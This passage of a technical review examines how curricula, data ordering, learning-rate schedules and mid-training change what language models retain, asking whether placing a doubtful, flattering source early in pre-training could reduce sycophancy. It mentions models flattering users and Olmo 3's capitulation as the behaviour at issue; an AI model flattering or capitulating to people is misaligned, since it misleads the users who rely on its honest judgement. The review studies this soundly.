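- inverse quadratic pacing: t_i = T · (10 − i)²/385

where 385 is the sum of the squares from 1 to 10. The inverse quadratic rule is the one that comes close to filtering out the hardest text, and the quadratic rule does the same to the easiest. Only linear pacing keeps the pool's natural proportions.

In a third scheme, interleaving, the model goes from easy to hard text ten times, training on 1 billion tokens each time. Any of these schemes could sort text by a quality score instead of difficulty, but if the best text comes last, the model trains on it when the learning rate is usually lowest.

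### Early leads and lasting gains

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks, mostly of common sense and language understanding.

With strict sorting, the models sorted by five of the six metrics led the shuffled model during roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then shrank, and by the end the sorted models were level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead. Sorting by lexical diversity did best, with a peak score 1.8% above the shuffled model's peak after 17.9% fewer steps. The model sorted by Reading Ease started behind and gradually caught up. With quadratic pacing, it finished 1.6% ahead.

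Interleaving by compression ratio matched the shuffled model's best score in 41.7% fewer steps, the largest reported saving. The paper's headline claim is that curricula save 18–45% of steps, but the 45% figure, from fertility with linear pacing, is for reaching 99.5% of that score.

When text is sorted strictly from easy to hard, a model that catches up after 60% of the run hasn't seen the hardest 40% of the text. If the developers stop there to save steps, they have filtered the corpus as well as ordered it.

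Zhang and colleagues checked whether leaving out hard text explained the gain in three settings where the score peaked early and then fell. They took the text each model had been trained on before its peak, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the one trained on all the text in shuffled order, but did worse than the models trained on the same text in its original order. Leaving out hard text therefore explains some of the gain, and order seems to explain the rest.

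The gains lasted longest when the researchers used sorting only as a warm-up, training a model on sorted text first and then on new, shuffled text. They compared this model with one trained on shuffled text throughout.

| Model size | Metric used for the warm-up | Tokens in the sorted phase | Tokens added or total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Lexical diversity | Up to 10 billion | 10 billion added | 2.6–3.5% |
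| 0.5 billion | Number of tokens | Up to 10 billion | 10 billion added | 2.2% |
| 0.5 billion | Reading Ease | 10 billion | 10 billion added | 1.5% |
| 1 billion | Reading Ease | Up to 20 billion | 10 billion added | 3.2% |
| 1 billion | Lexical diversity | Up to 20 billion | 10 billion added | 2.1% |
| 3 billion | Lexical diversity | 20 billion | 20 billion added | 2.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Lexical diversity | Up to 10 billion | 100 billion in total | 3.1% |

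The first row is a range because Zhang and colleagues continued training from two checkpoints of the sorted phase. Continuing from the best checkpoint gave a gain of 3.5%, and continuing from the last gave 2.6%. Continuing from the best checkpoint skips the hardest text, so filtering may account for part of the difference. The 100-billion-token run also started from the best checkpoint.

Even so, that run is the most interesting one for demotion, because at most a tenth of its text was sorted and the advantage remained after about 90 billion tokens of ordinary shuffled text. This gives developers a slight reason to doubt that later text will erase the effects of a doubtful source placed first. The result concerns general capability, though, and a habit such as flattery may fade faster or slower.

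The size of these gains is also uncertain. Some of the benchmarks were too hard for models this small. When the researchers compared two kinds of hardware, their models scored about 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50%, and 19% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers repeated six of the most promising settings and the baseline twice more, and the gains held on average. But they chose those settings for their good initial results, some of which were probably due to luck.

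The learning rate was also constant, so the results might not hold in large runs, where it usually falls.

Sorting text from easy to hard can conflict with sorting it by quality. The model trained in order of rising perplexity improved quickly and then got worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the most unpredictable text, which came last, was often noise. A developer trying to reduce the influence of such text might have wanted it early instead.

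### Longer runs and model size

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* followed much longer runs. The researchers used the designs of Pythia, a public suite of models for studying training, and trained models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same sequences of 2,048 tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high on one of three scores:

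- Age of acquisition is the average age at which people learn the words in the sequence.
- Word frequency is the average frequency of its words on a logarithmic scale.
- Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A sequence with 16 verbs, eight of them different, scores 8/√16 = 2.

For a model of 1 billion parameters, the researchers could afford only the shuffled order and verb variation.

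Sorting from low to high frequency puts text with the rarest words first, whereas Bengio and colleagues began with the most common words. The researchers justify the rare-first order by noting that the models' loss tended to be higher on text with more common words (a correlation of 0.73). Source code partly explains this. Its words are rare in everyday English, so it can look hard to a person, but its strict patterns make it easy for a model to predict. The scoring software also scored words missing from its dictionaries as zero, which pushed code, tables and foreign-language text towards the front.

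The researchers computed 14 statistics from the parameters at each checkpoint to see whether the curricula changed how learning unfolded. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a small number of unobserved states. With five states, models trained on all four orders went through the same sequence of phases, but sorting by frequency kept them longer in the second phase and the other two curricula kept them longer in the third. This joint analysis covered only the 14-million-parameter models, so it gives little evidence about whether larger models would also share the same phases across orders.

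Sorting helped the smallest models most. The likely reason is the last layer, which turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list is short, the layer can't represent all the predictions that language requires. Late in very long runs on shuffled text, the last layers of models with up to 160 million parameters came to depend heavily on a few directions, and the models' loss began to rise again. Models trained on sorted text largely avoided this problem.

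Shuffled training also gave noisier gradients in the models with 14 to 70 million parameters. At 410 million parameters, the differences between orders mostly disappeared, and the researchers don't treat their 1-billion-parameter runs as evidence of a lasting advantage.

The amount of training matters here as well as the number of parameters. The smallest model was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter, compared with 20 in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. For the 410-million-parameter model, the same number of tokens is about 730 per parameter, much closer to the roughly 850 used to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On this evidence, avoiding late damage to the output layer is not a strong reason to expect sorting to help a modern model.

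Sorting also had mixed effects on what the models learned. On a test of one kind of English question, sorting by verb variation improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average over the five smaller sizes. Accuracy was 54.6% with sorting and 42.4% with shuffling at 14 million parameters, but 82.2% and 83.7% at 410 million. Sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average. The researchers picked these tests because the differences recurred, so the results don't represent the overall effect on grammar.

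One control gives better evidence that order matters. The researchers trained a 31-million-parameter model on the same text with the verb-variation order reversed. It was less accurate than the model trained in the original order for most of the run, and it did not show that model's late advantage over shuffling.

However, reversing the order of difficulty also reversed the order of sources. In the frequency curriculum, code from GitHub and questions from Stack Exchange came mostly near the start, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages near the end. To test difficulty alone, researchers could sort the text within each source and keep the mix of sources constant throughout training.

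The timing of the comparison matters in both long and short runs. Most of Zhang and colleagues' sorted models led early and then lost much of that lead. In the Pythia experiments, the different data orders gave similar results for the first 10 to 60 billion tokens, and differences appeared much later. A result from the middle of training can therefore exaggerate a lasting benefit or miss one.

### Curricula in the BabyLM challenges

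Many teams have independently tested curricula in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than either 10 million or 100 million words. Most children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so a child's path from simple to complex language is an obvious pattern to copy. Teams could usually train their models on the same words many times.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account of the first round in 2023, reports that 13 of the 31 teams tried some kind of curriculum, which made it the most popular approach. Teams sorted sentences by length, word frequency, surprise or grammatical complexity, ordered whole datasets from children's speech to encyclopedias, or gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most saw no consistent improvement. The winning entries in both main tracks relied on a better architecture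 and very long training, with more than 2,000 passes over the smaller dataset.

A leaderboard can't isolate the effect of order, because entries also differ in architecture and training length. Contextualizer, a model from one of the teams that sorted whole datasets, won the track that allowed extra non-text data. It trained on one source at a time and changed the order of sources on every pass. But the team also built new training samples by combining pieces of text from different contexts, 40 times for each piece, and this alone could explain the win.

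*CLIMB* (2023) is stronger evidence because it compares each curriculum with a baseline from the same study. It tests three approaches on models trained on 10 million words: restricting the vocabulary early in training, changing the order of the text, and starting with an easier prediction task. None consistently improved results across the language tests, although a few tasks improved slightly. Choosing the architecture and training settings carefully helped much more.

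Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues cite *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) as finding that fixed sorting rules have no consistent positive effect. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner of one 10-million-word ranking changed which words it hid from the model as training went on. This is a curriculum in the prediction task, and it doesn't require reordering the documents.

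Results from post-training are similar. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested curricula on artificial reasoning problems during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With a fixed training budget, the easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random sampling.

### Ranking text by its influence

These failures might mean that people are bad at judging which text is difficult for a model. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a trained model to rank documents. The method starts with the gradient of the loss on a document, which describes how training on that document would change the parameters. If two documents have similar gradients, training on one should lower the loss on the other.

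Influence, in their sense, is how much training on one document should help the model predict the rest of the corpus. For document z at checkpoint t, it is

φ_t(z) = g_t(z) · ḡ_t

where g_t(z) is the document's gradient, scaled to length one, and ḡ_t is the average of those scaled gradients over all training documents. Suppose nine documents push the parameters in the same direction and a tenth pushes at a right angle to them. Each of the nine scores 0.9, and the tenth scores 0.1. A high score therefore means that a document is typical of the corpus. It doesn't mean that the document is true, well written or free of flattery, and if the corpus were mostly flattering, the flattering documents could well score highest.

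Schoenegger and colleagues first trained a model on shuffled text for ten passes, saving a checkpoint after each. They then computed every document's influence at every checkpoint, using only the gradients for the parameters that represent input tokens, and used the scores to arrange the text for a new model. This takes much more computation than counting words. Computing the scores one checkpoint at a time took about 44 hours per dataset on average, while training one of their models took a little over two hours on four GPUs.

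They trained two kinds of model on datasets of about 10 million words. Their version of RoBERTa had 126 million parameters and predicted hidden words from the text on both sides. Their Llama model had 97 million parameters and predicted the next token. The table shows average accuracy in the two cases where influence gave its largest gains.

| How the text was arranged | RoBERTa, 2024 BabyLM data | Llama, data balanced across five stages |
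|---|---|---|
| Random order | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| Best influence curriculum | 59.0% | 58.2% |
| Hand-made order of sources | 58.3% | 52.2% |
| Rising vocabulary variety | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| Rising perplexity | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa and 4.62 for Llama. The RoBERTa gain reflects selecting text by influence rather than ordering it. For each pass, the researchers dropped the least influential half of the documents, shuffled the rest, and kept the total number of words the same.

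The random baseline seems unusually weak given the rest of the RoBERTa column. Every curriculum beat it on this dataset, most by more than 8 points, and the hand-made order of sources came within 0.7 points of the best influence method. The Llama model trained on the same shuffled text scored 54.1%. Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of architecture, data and curriculum, so a baseline that scored low by chance could have inflated all the gains in that column.

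The Llama result is a better test because the winning model was trained on documents in order, from low influence to high. Its advantage over random order is large enough to take seriously. But sorting by perplexity under a very simple word-count model gained 3.97 points without any gradient calculations. With one run of each method, the 0.65-point difference between them is weak evidence that sorting by influence works better.

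Selecting by influence also changed the mix of sources. Speech addressed to children made up 54% of the documents in the 2024 BabyLM data but only 28% of the words, because each document was short. The influence score counts documents rather than words, so these short transcripts dominated the average gradient. After the researchers discarded the less influential half, speech addressed to children accounted for over 90% of the examples. Developers who used such a score on a web corpus could demote sources simply because they were small.

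### The company a document keeps

Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent difference between sorting documents by rising and by falling influence. If difficulty explained the gains, reversing the order should have made the models worse. The researchers suggest that the gains may come from grouping, because any sorted order puts documents with similar scores into the same batch.

One of their own experiments supports this. It alternated blocks of high-influence and low-influence text and shuffled the documents inside each block, so similar documents stayed together but the text didn't progress from easy to hard. For RoBERTa on the 2024 data, this order gained 10.19 points over random order, compared with 11.00 for a steady rise in influence. For Llama on the balanced data, the gains were 4.18 and 4.62. But grouping isn't reliable either, since alternating blocks gave no significant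 benefit in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

Grouping reduces the variety in a batch, which has a cost. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* gives a formula for the variance of the gradient when a share ρ of the text is hard and the rest is easy:

σ² = (1 − ρ)v_easy + ρv_hard + ρ(1 − ρ)‖μ_easy − μ_hard‖²

Here v is the variance within a group, and μ is the group's average gradient. The last term comes from the difference between the groups. Suppose that half the text is hard, each group has a variance of 1, and the squared distance between the averages is 4. The variance for mixed text is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. Sorting would halve this to 1, but it might not improve the model, because each batch would then pull the model towards one kind of text instead of the corpus as a whole.

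The danger is greatest when the model never returns to earlier data. In some of Schoenegger and colleagues' curricula, the model trained in each pass on one tenth of the corpus, selected by influence, and never returned to it. These curricula lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.1 to 5.0 points compared with random order, the worst results in the study. A forum that appears only in the first part of training would be in a similar position, although training on the rest of the corpus could continue as normal.

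A test of early placement would therefore need more than a shuffled baseline. Suppose researchers put all the forum text in the first tenth of training, and the finished model flatters people less than the baseline does. The cause might be the text's early position, or it might be that forum posts no longer shared batches with other documents. To separate the two, researchers could train a third model with forum-only batches spread evenly through training. If it flattered people as little as the early-forum model, early placement wouldn't explain the reduction.

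## Saving the best text for the end of training

Few developers sort a whole corpus, but many keep their best text for the end of pre-training. They expect the finished model to retain recent text best, and the same practice might weaken the influence of unreliable text that came earlier. However, the learning rate usually falls towards the end, so the best text arrives when each batch changes the model least. The experiments below measure capability or prediction loss, not sycophancy.

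### How a falling learning rate weights text

Every update combines a useful direction, which most batches share, with random error from the documents in the batch. Large steps make fast progress but keep the parameters moving around a good setting, and smaller steps let them settle. Shrinking the steps by lowering the learning rate has a large benefit for shuffled text. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model while lowering the rate linearly to zero. After 80 tokens per parameter, it had a lower loss than a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

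Step size acts as a weight on the text, so lowering the learning rate during training has the drawback of giving the last text the least weight. Suppose the rate falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a run of length 1. The area under the rate is 1/2 for the whole run and f²/2 for the last fraction f, which forms a triangle with base f and height f. The last fraction f therefore receives f² of the summed step size. For the last 10% of the text, that is 1%, compared with 10% at a constant rate.

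| Learning rate | Summed step size in the first tenth | Summed step size in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 10% |
| Constant, then falling to zero over the last 18% (WSD) | 11% | 1.8% |
| Linear fall to a third of the peak | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Linear fall to a tenth of the peak | 17% | 2.6% |
| Linear fall to zero | 19% | 1% |
| Cosine fall to zero | 20% | 0.2% |

The figures for WSD (warmup-stable-decay) are based on a decay phase in which the learning rate falls steeply at first and then levels off. A cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave, so it is nearly flat at both ends. All the figures exclude the short warm-up at the start.

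### Sorted text at constant and falling rates

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that sorting text by quality has brought only small gains because the model trains on the best text last, when the learning rate is lowest.

They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and used a classifier's quality scores to order the text. The learning rate peaked at 0.003 and, in the runs where it decayed, fell to 0.00001. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning.

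| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last | Worst text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80% | 49.37% | 45.79% |
| Cosine | 49.13% | 49.73% | 47.63% |
| WSD | 50.56% | 50.34% | – |

Putting the best text last gained 1.57 points with a constant learning rate and 0.60 points with a cosine schedule, but lost 0.22 points with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. In further runs, the researchers varied how far the learning rate fell and how long the decay lasted, up to 37% of training. The sorted model's advantage in loss on high-quality text shrank as the decay became longer or deeper.

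The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. At a constant learning rate, the whole gain comes from two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, on which the sorted model scored 5.6 and 9.0 points higher. Its average on the other six benchmarks was slightly lower than the shuffled model's. The loss figures are also limited, because the researchers measured loss on the 100,000 highest-scoring documents from a held-out part of the corpus, which resemble the text that the sorted model saw last.

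The table also shows why developers wouldn't stop lowering the learning rate. Shuffled text with WSD beat sorted text at a constant rate by 1.19 points, so the settling effect helped more than the better order did.

Luo and colleagues support their argument with a small mathematical model. A parameter starts at distance L from its correct value, and the training examples lie at distances from L down to 0. If the examples are shuffled, the parameter settles about L/2 from the correct value, so the squared error is about 0.25L². If they are sorted from far to near and the learning rate falls over the last tenth of the run, the parameter ends near the average of the last tenth of the examples, 0.05L away, and the squared error is 0.0025L². Luo and colleagues say that sorting fails to improve on shuffling because neither error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the sorted error is still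 100 times smaller. Their model therefore predicts a large benefit from sorting under an ordinary schedule, which they did not find in their experiments.

The learning-rate schedule might also have hidden a benefit of sorting the text in earlier work. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used Pythia's original learning-rate settings for every order in their 300-billion-token runs, so their results can't show whether a different schedule would have suited the sorted text better.

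### Keeping the steps large

One remedy is to lower the learning rate less. In Luo and colleagues' runs, sorted text did best with a final learning rate of about 0.001, a third of the peak, and it then beat shuffled text trained with the final rate that worked best for shuffled text. Another remedy is to keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of the last few checkpoints, which cancels some of the random error without shrinking the steps.

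Averaging the last six checkpoints gave a score of 50.95% with sorted text and 49.94% with shuffled text. The strongest ordinary recipe, shuffled text with WSD, scored 50.56%. Averaging therefore helped mainly when combined with sorting, though the 0.39-point lead over the ordinary recipe is small.

Averaging checkpoints also gives less weight to the latest text. In a plain average of six checkpoints, updates made before the first checkpoint count in full. Updates between the first and second count five sixths, and those between the fifth and sixth count only one sixth. The effect resembles a falling learning rate, except that the model took full-size steps throughout and only the updates between the first and last checkpoints are given less weight.

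The researchers also tried a two-phase run, with 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text followed by 5 billion tokens of better text. Combining three changes (sorting the text by quality, lowering the learning rate only moderately, and averaging checkpoints) gained 1.68 points over shuffled text with the usual learning rate schedule.

Developers can also change the batch size. Halving it produces twice as many updates from the same text, each with more random error. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) shrink the batch when the good text arrives, keep it small for a while, and then enlarge it to reduce the error at the end. They tested this on a 15-billion-parameter model during mid-training on 108 billion tokens. Average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with WSD and 2.98 points higher than with a cosine schedule.

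Benchmark scores at the end of pre-training may not be the right target. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that keeping the learning rate constant gave better results after supervised fine-tuning than decaying it. A schedule that maximizes the base model's benchmark scores could therefore produce a worse assistant.

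### What survives later training

Summed step size is only a rough guide to influence because it ignores what happens to an update afterwards. The usual optimiser, AdamW, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay, and then adds the new update. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use this to calculate the weight of update i in the final parameters:

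c_i = η_i λ · Π_{j>i} (1 − η_j λ)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. The first part depends on the size of the step, and the product is the shrinkage from all later steps.

Suppose ηλ sums to 5 over a run held at the peak learning rate. The last tenth of the updates then has 39% of the weight in the final parameters and the first tenth has 0.4%, although their steps were the same size. If the rate instead falls linearly from the same peak to zero, the last tenth has 2.5% and the first tenth has 5%. The first tenth's steps add up to 19 times the last tenth's, but its weight in the final parameters is only twice as large. Under this schedule, text seen a little after the middle of the run has the most weight.

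Early updates also lose their effect as the rest of the model changes around them. Bergsma and colleagues therefore add a correction that favours later text. To measure what the model retained, they take the finished model and compute its loss on each training batch in the original order. Where this "re-evaluation curve" is low, the model has retained the text well. They predict its shape with

1 − √c(t) · t^m

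where t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the surviving weight scaled for comparison across runs, and m is an exponent they estimate from small models. A larger m means that early text has less effect than its surviving weight suggests.

The researchers tested whether good text works best at the curve's lowest point. They trained ten models of 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mix with more code, putting the code mix in a different tenth of the run each time. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The code mix worked best when placed before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after the drop. When the learning rate instead fell linearly to zero, the curve reached its lowest point shortly before the end of training and then rose.

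A larger model with 3.9 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. It had already finished training on 900 billion tokens and was then trained on 18 billion more, including a block of 1.3 billion tokens with extra maths. At all three learning rates tested, placing the block halfway through the added training worked better than placing it at the end.

Text can even come too late in training to have much effect. Meta tried ending the training of its Llama 3 models on practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The 8-billion-parameter model improved considerably on the test, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final stretch was 40 million tokens, in batches of 16 million. The model therefore received only about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero. Its size may also have mattered, since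 a stronger model has less to gain from school maths.

### Introducing the good text earlier

Developers could also avoid the smallest steps by introducing the good text sooner and mixing it with ordinary text. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tests this in more than 250 runs. In the main setup, the researchers trained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more. Mathematical web pages made up 10%, 25% or 48% of that final stretch, and were either placed in a pure block at the end or mixed with web text from an earlier point.

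When the learning rate fell throughout the final stretch, mixing the maths text in earlier gave a lower loss on maths text than saving it for a block of only maths at the end, but when the learning rate was constant, the block at the end did better. Both results held for all three amounts of maths text.

The f-squared rule gives a simple explanation. Let maths make up a fraction α of the final stretch, and let γ be its share of each batch once it enters. It then occupies the last α/γ of the stretch. If the rate falls linearly to zero, its share of the summed step size is

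γ · (α/γ)² = α²/γ

Suppose the best text makes up a share α = 10% of the training tokens, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. If that text is in a pure block at the end, it receives 1% of the summed learning rate. If it is mixed evenly with web text over the last 20% of training, it receives 2%. With a constant learning rate, it receives 10% either way, and the pure block has the advantage that less training follows the best text.

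In all 19 comparisons of when to lower the learning rate, it worked best to keep the rate high after maths was added and lower it only during the last 10–40% of the period that contained maths.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, gives another example of how the effect of late curated text depends on the learning-rate schedule. The developers raised the share of curated text over the last 10% of training. With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, this gave the best score of four recipes, 38.10. With a cosine schedule, it scored slightly below the run without extra curated text. Both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate. If the WSD decay was linear, the last 10% of training accounted for about 5.8% of the learning rate summed over all steps, compared with 2.0% under cosine.

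### Mid-training in open models

Changing the data mix near the end of training is easier than sorting billions of documents. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) gave small, specialised datasets more weight at the end to improve performance, a method they call domain upsampling. This has since become a separate stage called mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes mid-training samples for OLMo 2 of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of high-quality text and synthetic maths.

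Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training mix made up only 1.7% of the tokens in the model's first two stages of training. About 20% of the mix was code, 19% maths, 14% questions and answers and 8% worked reasoning, along with a small share of instruction data. A third was web pages and scientific PDFs, which the developers kept so that the text wouldn't change too abruptly.

Ettinger and colleagues chose the sources by running short trials, usually with 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text. Some of the gains look very large.

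| Dataset | Benchmark | Gain in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths data from OLMo 2 | GSM8K (school maths) | 38.2 | The model before the trial |
| Maths web pages rewritten by a model | GSM8K | 27.4 | The model before the trial |
| Maths web pages rewritten by a model | MATH (competition maths) | 18.5 | The model before the trial |
| Python code rewritten by a model | HumanEval (programming) | 5.0 | The model before the trial |
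| Reddit posts rewritten as quizzes | MMLU (general knowledge) | 3 | A trial with web text only |

In the first four rows, the model also received more training and a falling learning rate during the trial, so those rows don't isolate the effect of the dataset. The last row has the better comparison, and its gain is much smaller. The OLMo 2 maths data was made to raise GSM8K scores, so the gain in the first row doesn't show how much other abilities improved.

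Ettinger and colleagues left chat and question-and-answer data out of the main pre-training stage, partly because it has an outsized effect on evaluation results. The jump in Olmo 3's capitulation coincided with the same late stage, so a small amount of text added late in training may change how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

Averaging model weights can also help in mid-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training three versions of a model on slightly different forms of Olmo 3's data mix, each with a linearly decreasing learning rate. An equal average of the three versions' weights performed better than any single version. Every version had its good text at the end, so the result doesn't show whether putting it there helps.

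### What this means for doubtful text

In the hypothetical one-trillion-token run, the developers could keep all 100 billion forum tokens but show them only in the first half. The table shows the two measures of influence for that choice, with the same weight decay as in the example above.

| Where the forum text falls | Constant rate: summed step size | Constant rate: surviving weight | Linear fall to zero: summed step size | Linear fall to zero: surviving weight |
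|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 10% | 9.9% | 10% | 9.2% |
| First half only | 10% | 1.5% | 15% | 9.1% |
| Second half only | 10% | 18.4% | 5% | 9.3% |

With a constant learning rate, moving the forum text earlier cuts its surviving weight by a factor of more than six. With a linearly falling rate, the move barely matters, because the larger early steps almost exactly cancel the extra shrinkage from weight decay. Weaker weight decay would leave more of the early text, and early placement could then increase the forum's influence. The correction that Bergsma and colleagues apply for later changes in the model lowers the estimated influence of early text.

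Weight decay can also shrink weights without removing a habit. Training will keep restoring the habit if later text contains it too, as it probably would with flattery. Later text that is mostly code may do little to change how the model talks to people. Early placement works best when later text covers the same situations and shows different behaviour.

There is some evidence that later text can displace what a model learned earlier. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, loss on ordinary web text generally rose as the researchers concentrated the maths at the end of training, even though the total amount of web text stayed the same. This happened with both constant and falling learning rates. The model became worse at predicting a source that was missing from the last part of training, and a developer would want that effect for a doubtful source. But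 the experiment measured only loss on web text as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any particular habit faded.

Luo and colleagues suggest that forgetting might weaken the influence of toxic text in the same way. In their two-phase run with averaged checkpoints, average accuracy was 47.45% when they sorted only the better text in the second phase, and 48.69% when they also sorted the poorer text in the first. They conjecture that the model forgot some toxic documents that cleaning had missed. However, they measured capability, not toxicity. Sorting the first phase also moved its best documents closer to the end, which could explain the gain even if the model forgot no toxic text.

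Doubtful text placed last gets small training steps, but little training follows to overwrite its effect. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, putting the worst text last lowered scores by 2.01 points compared with shuffling when the learning rate was constant. With a cosine schedule, it still lowered them by 1.50 points, even though the last tenth of the text received only about 0.2% of the summed step size. Some of that drop may come from using up the best text early, but the result gives developers little reason to think doubtful text is safe at the end of training. Small final steps would also limit the benefit of adding text about well-behaved AI at the end.

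Theories of when to use good text may apply poorly to flattery for another reason. Zhu and colleagues model low-quality text as correct answers with larger random errors, which smaller steps or larger batches can average out. Flattering text consistently pushes the model towards agreement, so averaging would preserve that push.

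## Tests of order alone and of late edits to the data

Experiments on sorting and scheduling mostly measured general capability. Other researchers have tracked something narrower through training, such as a passage, a fact or a choice of pronoun, which comes closer to testing whether a doubtful source keeps its influence. Some kept the text fixed and changed only its position. Others edited the text that a partly trained model had yet to train on. These late edits changed behaviour more strikingly, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of order than they first appear.

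### Swapping pronouns near the end of training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Pythia*. Their models trained on about 300 billion tokens in a recorded order, so the researchers could return to a checkpoint and repeat the rest of the run exactly. They retrained models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the last 21 billion tokens (7% of training) after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in that text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model only, they also replaced the pronouns in the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

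They then ran two tests of gender bias. WinoBias uses sentences about people in various occupations, and the score was how often the model gave a higher probability to the pronoun that fits the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score was how often the more stereotyped sentence was easier for the model to predict.

Models of all four sizes chose stereotyped pronouns less often on WinoBias, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring them to favouring the opposite ones. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, barely changed.

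The comparison is unusually well controlled because the original models had seen the same documents in the same order. The measurements are less reliable because neither test was designed for models that generate text, and the CrowS-Pairs scores varied enough during training that the researchers couldn't say whether the model or the test was unstable. A model that always preferred "she" would also score 50% on a test with equal numbers of male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs, although it might still associate jobs with genders. Such a preference wouldn't explain the reversal in the largest model.

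Social bias is a disposition, like sycophancy, so this experiment is more relevant to sycophancy than most. But Biderman and colleagues tested base models, and post-training might undo the change.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

Other researchers used Olmo 3's public data and checkpoints to make a more precise edit. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* first shows that starting the 7-billion-parameter base model's answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raises its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

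"Okay" also opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To find out whether the examples had given the word its effect, the researchers trained three copies of the model from the same checkpoint, with the same recipe, document order and random seed. Each copy trained on a different version of a 10-billion-token mid-training mix:

- The base mix had no edits.
- The rename mix had "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout.
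- The redirect mix started from the rename mix and put "Okay," in place of the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents.

When the researchers supplied "Chicken" as the opening word, the model trained on the base mix solved 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems, while the model trained on the rename mix solved 37.2%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 2.2% to 60.6%. In one case, the base-mix model invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The rename-mix model still used "chicken" for a bird or food in other contexts. The effect also appeared in a longer run on 100 billion tokens, and the researchers repeated similar edits on SmolLM3.

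The result for "Okay" matters more to anyone hoping to demote a source. The rename mix no longer contained the word, and the probability that the model would begin with it after the full stop and line breaks fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves, the model solved 38.3% of the problems, slightly more than with "Chicken". "Okay" had already helped before mid-training, which may be why it still worked afterwards.

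Late text without the word "Okay" had therefore made the model stop using it, but had not changed what the model did after it. Similarly, a developer who removes flattering text from the end of training might get a model that rarely opens with praise but flatters as much as before once a user's message prompts it. Post-training might also bring back the opening praise. In the unedited Olmo 3 model, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

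The redirect mix gave "Okay" a competing use, and the researchers report that they could remove an existing cue's effect. Showing the model something different in the same situation seems to work better than showing it nothing.

Another edit replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, but accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12% to 15%.

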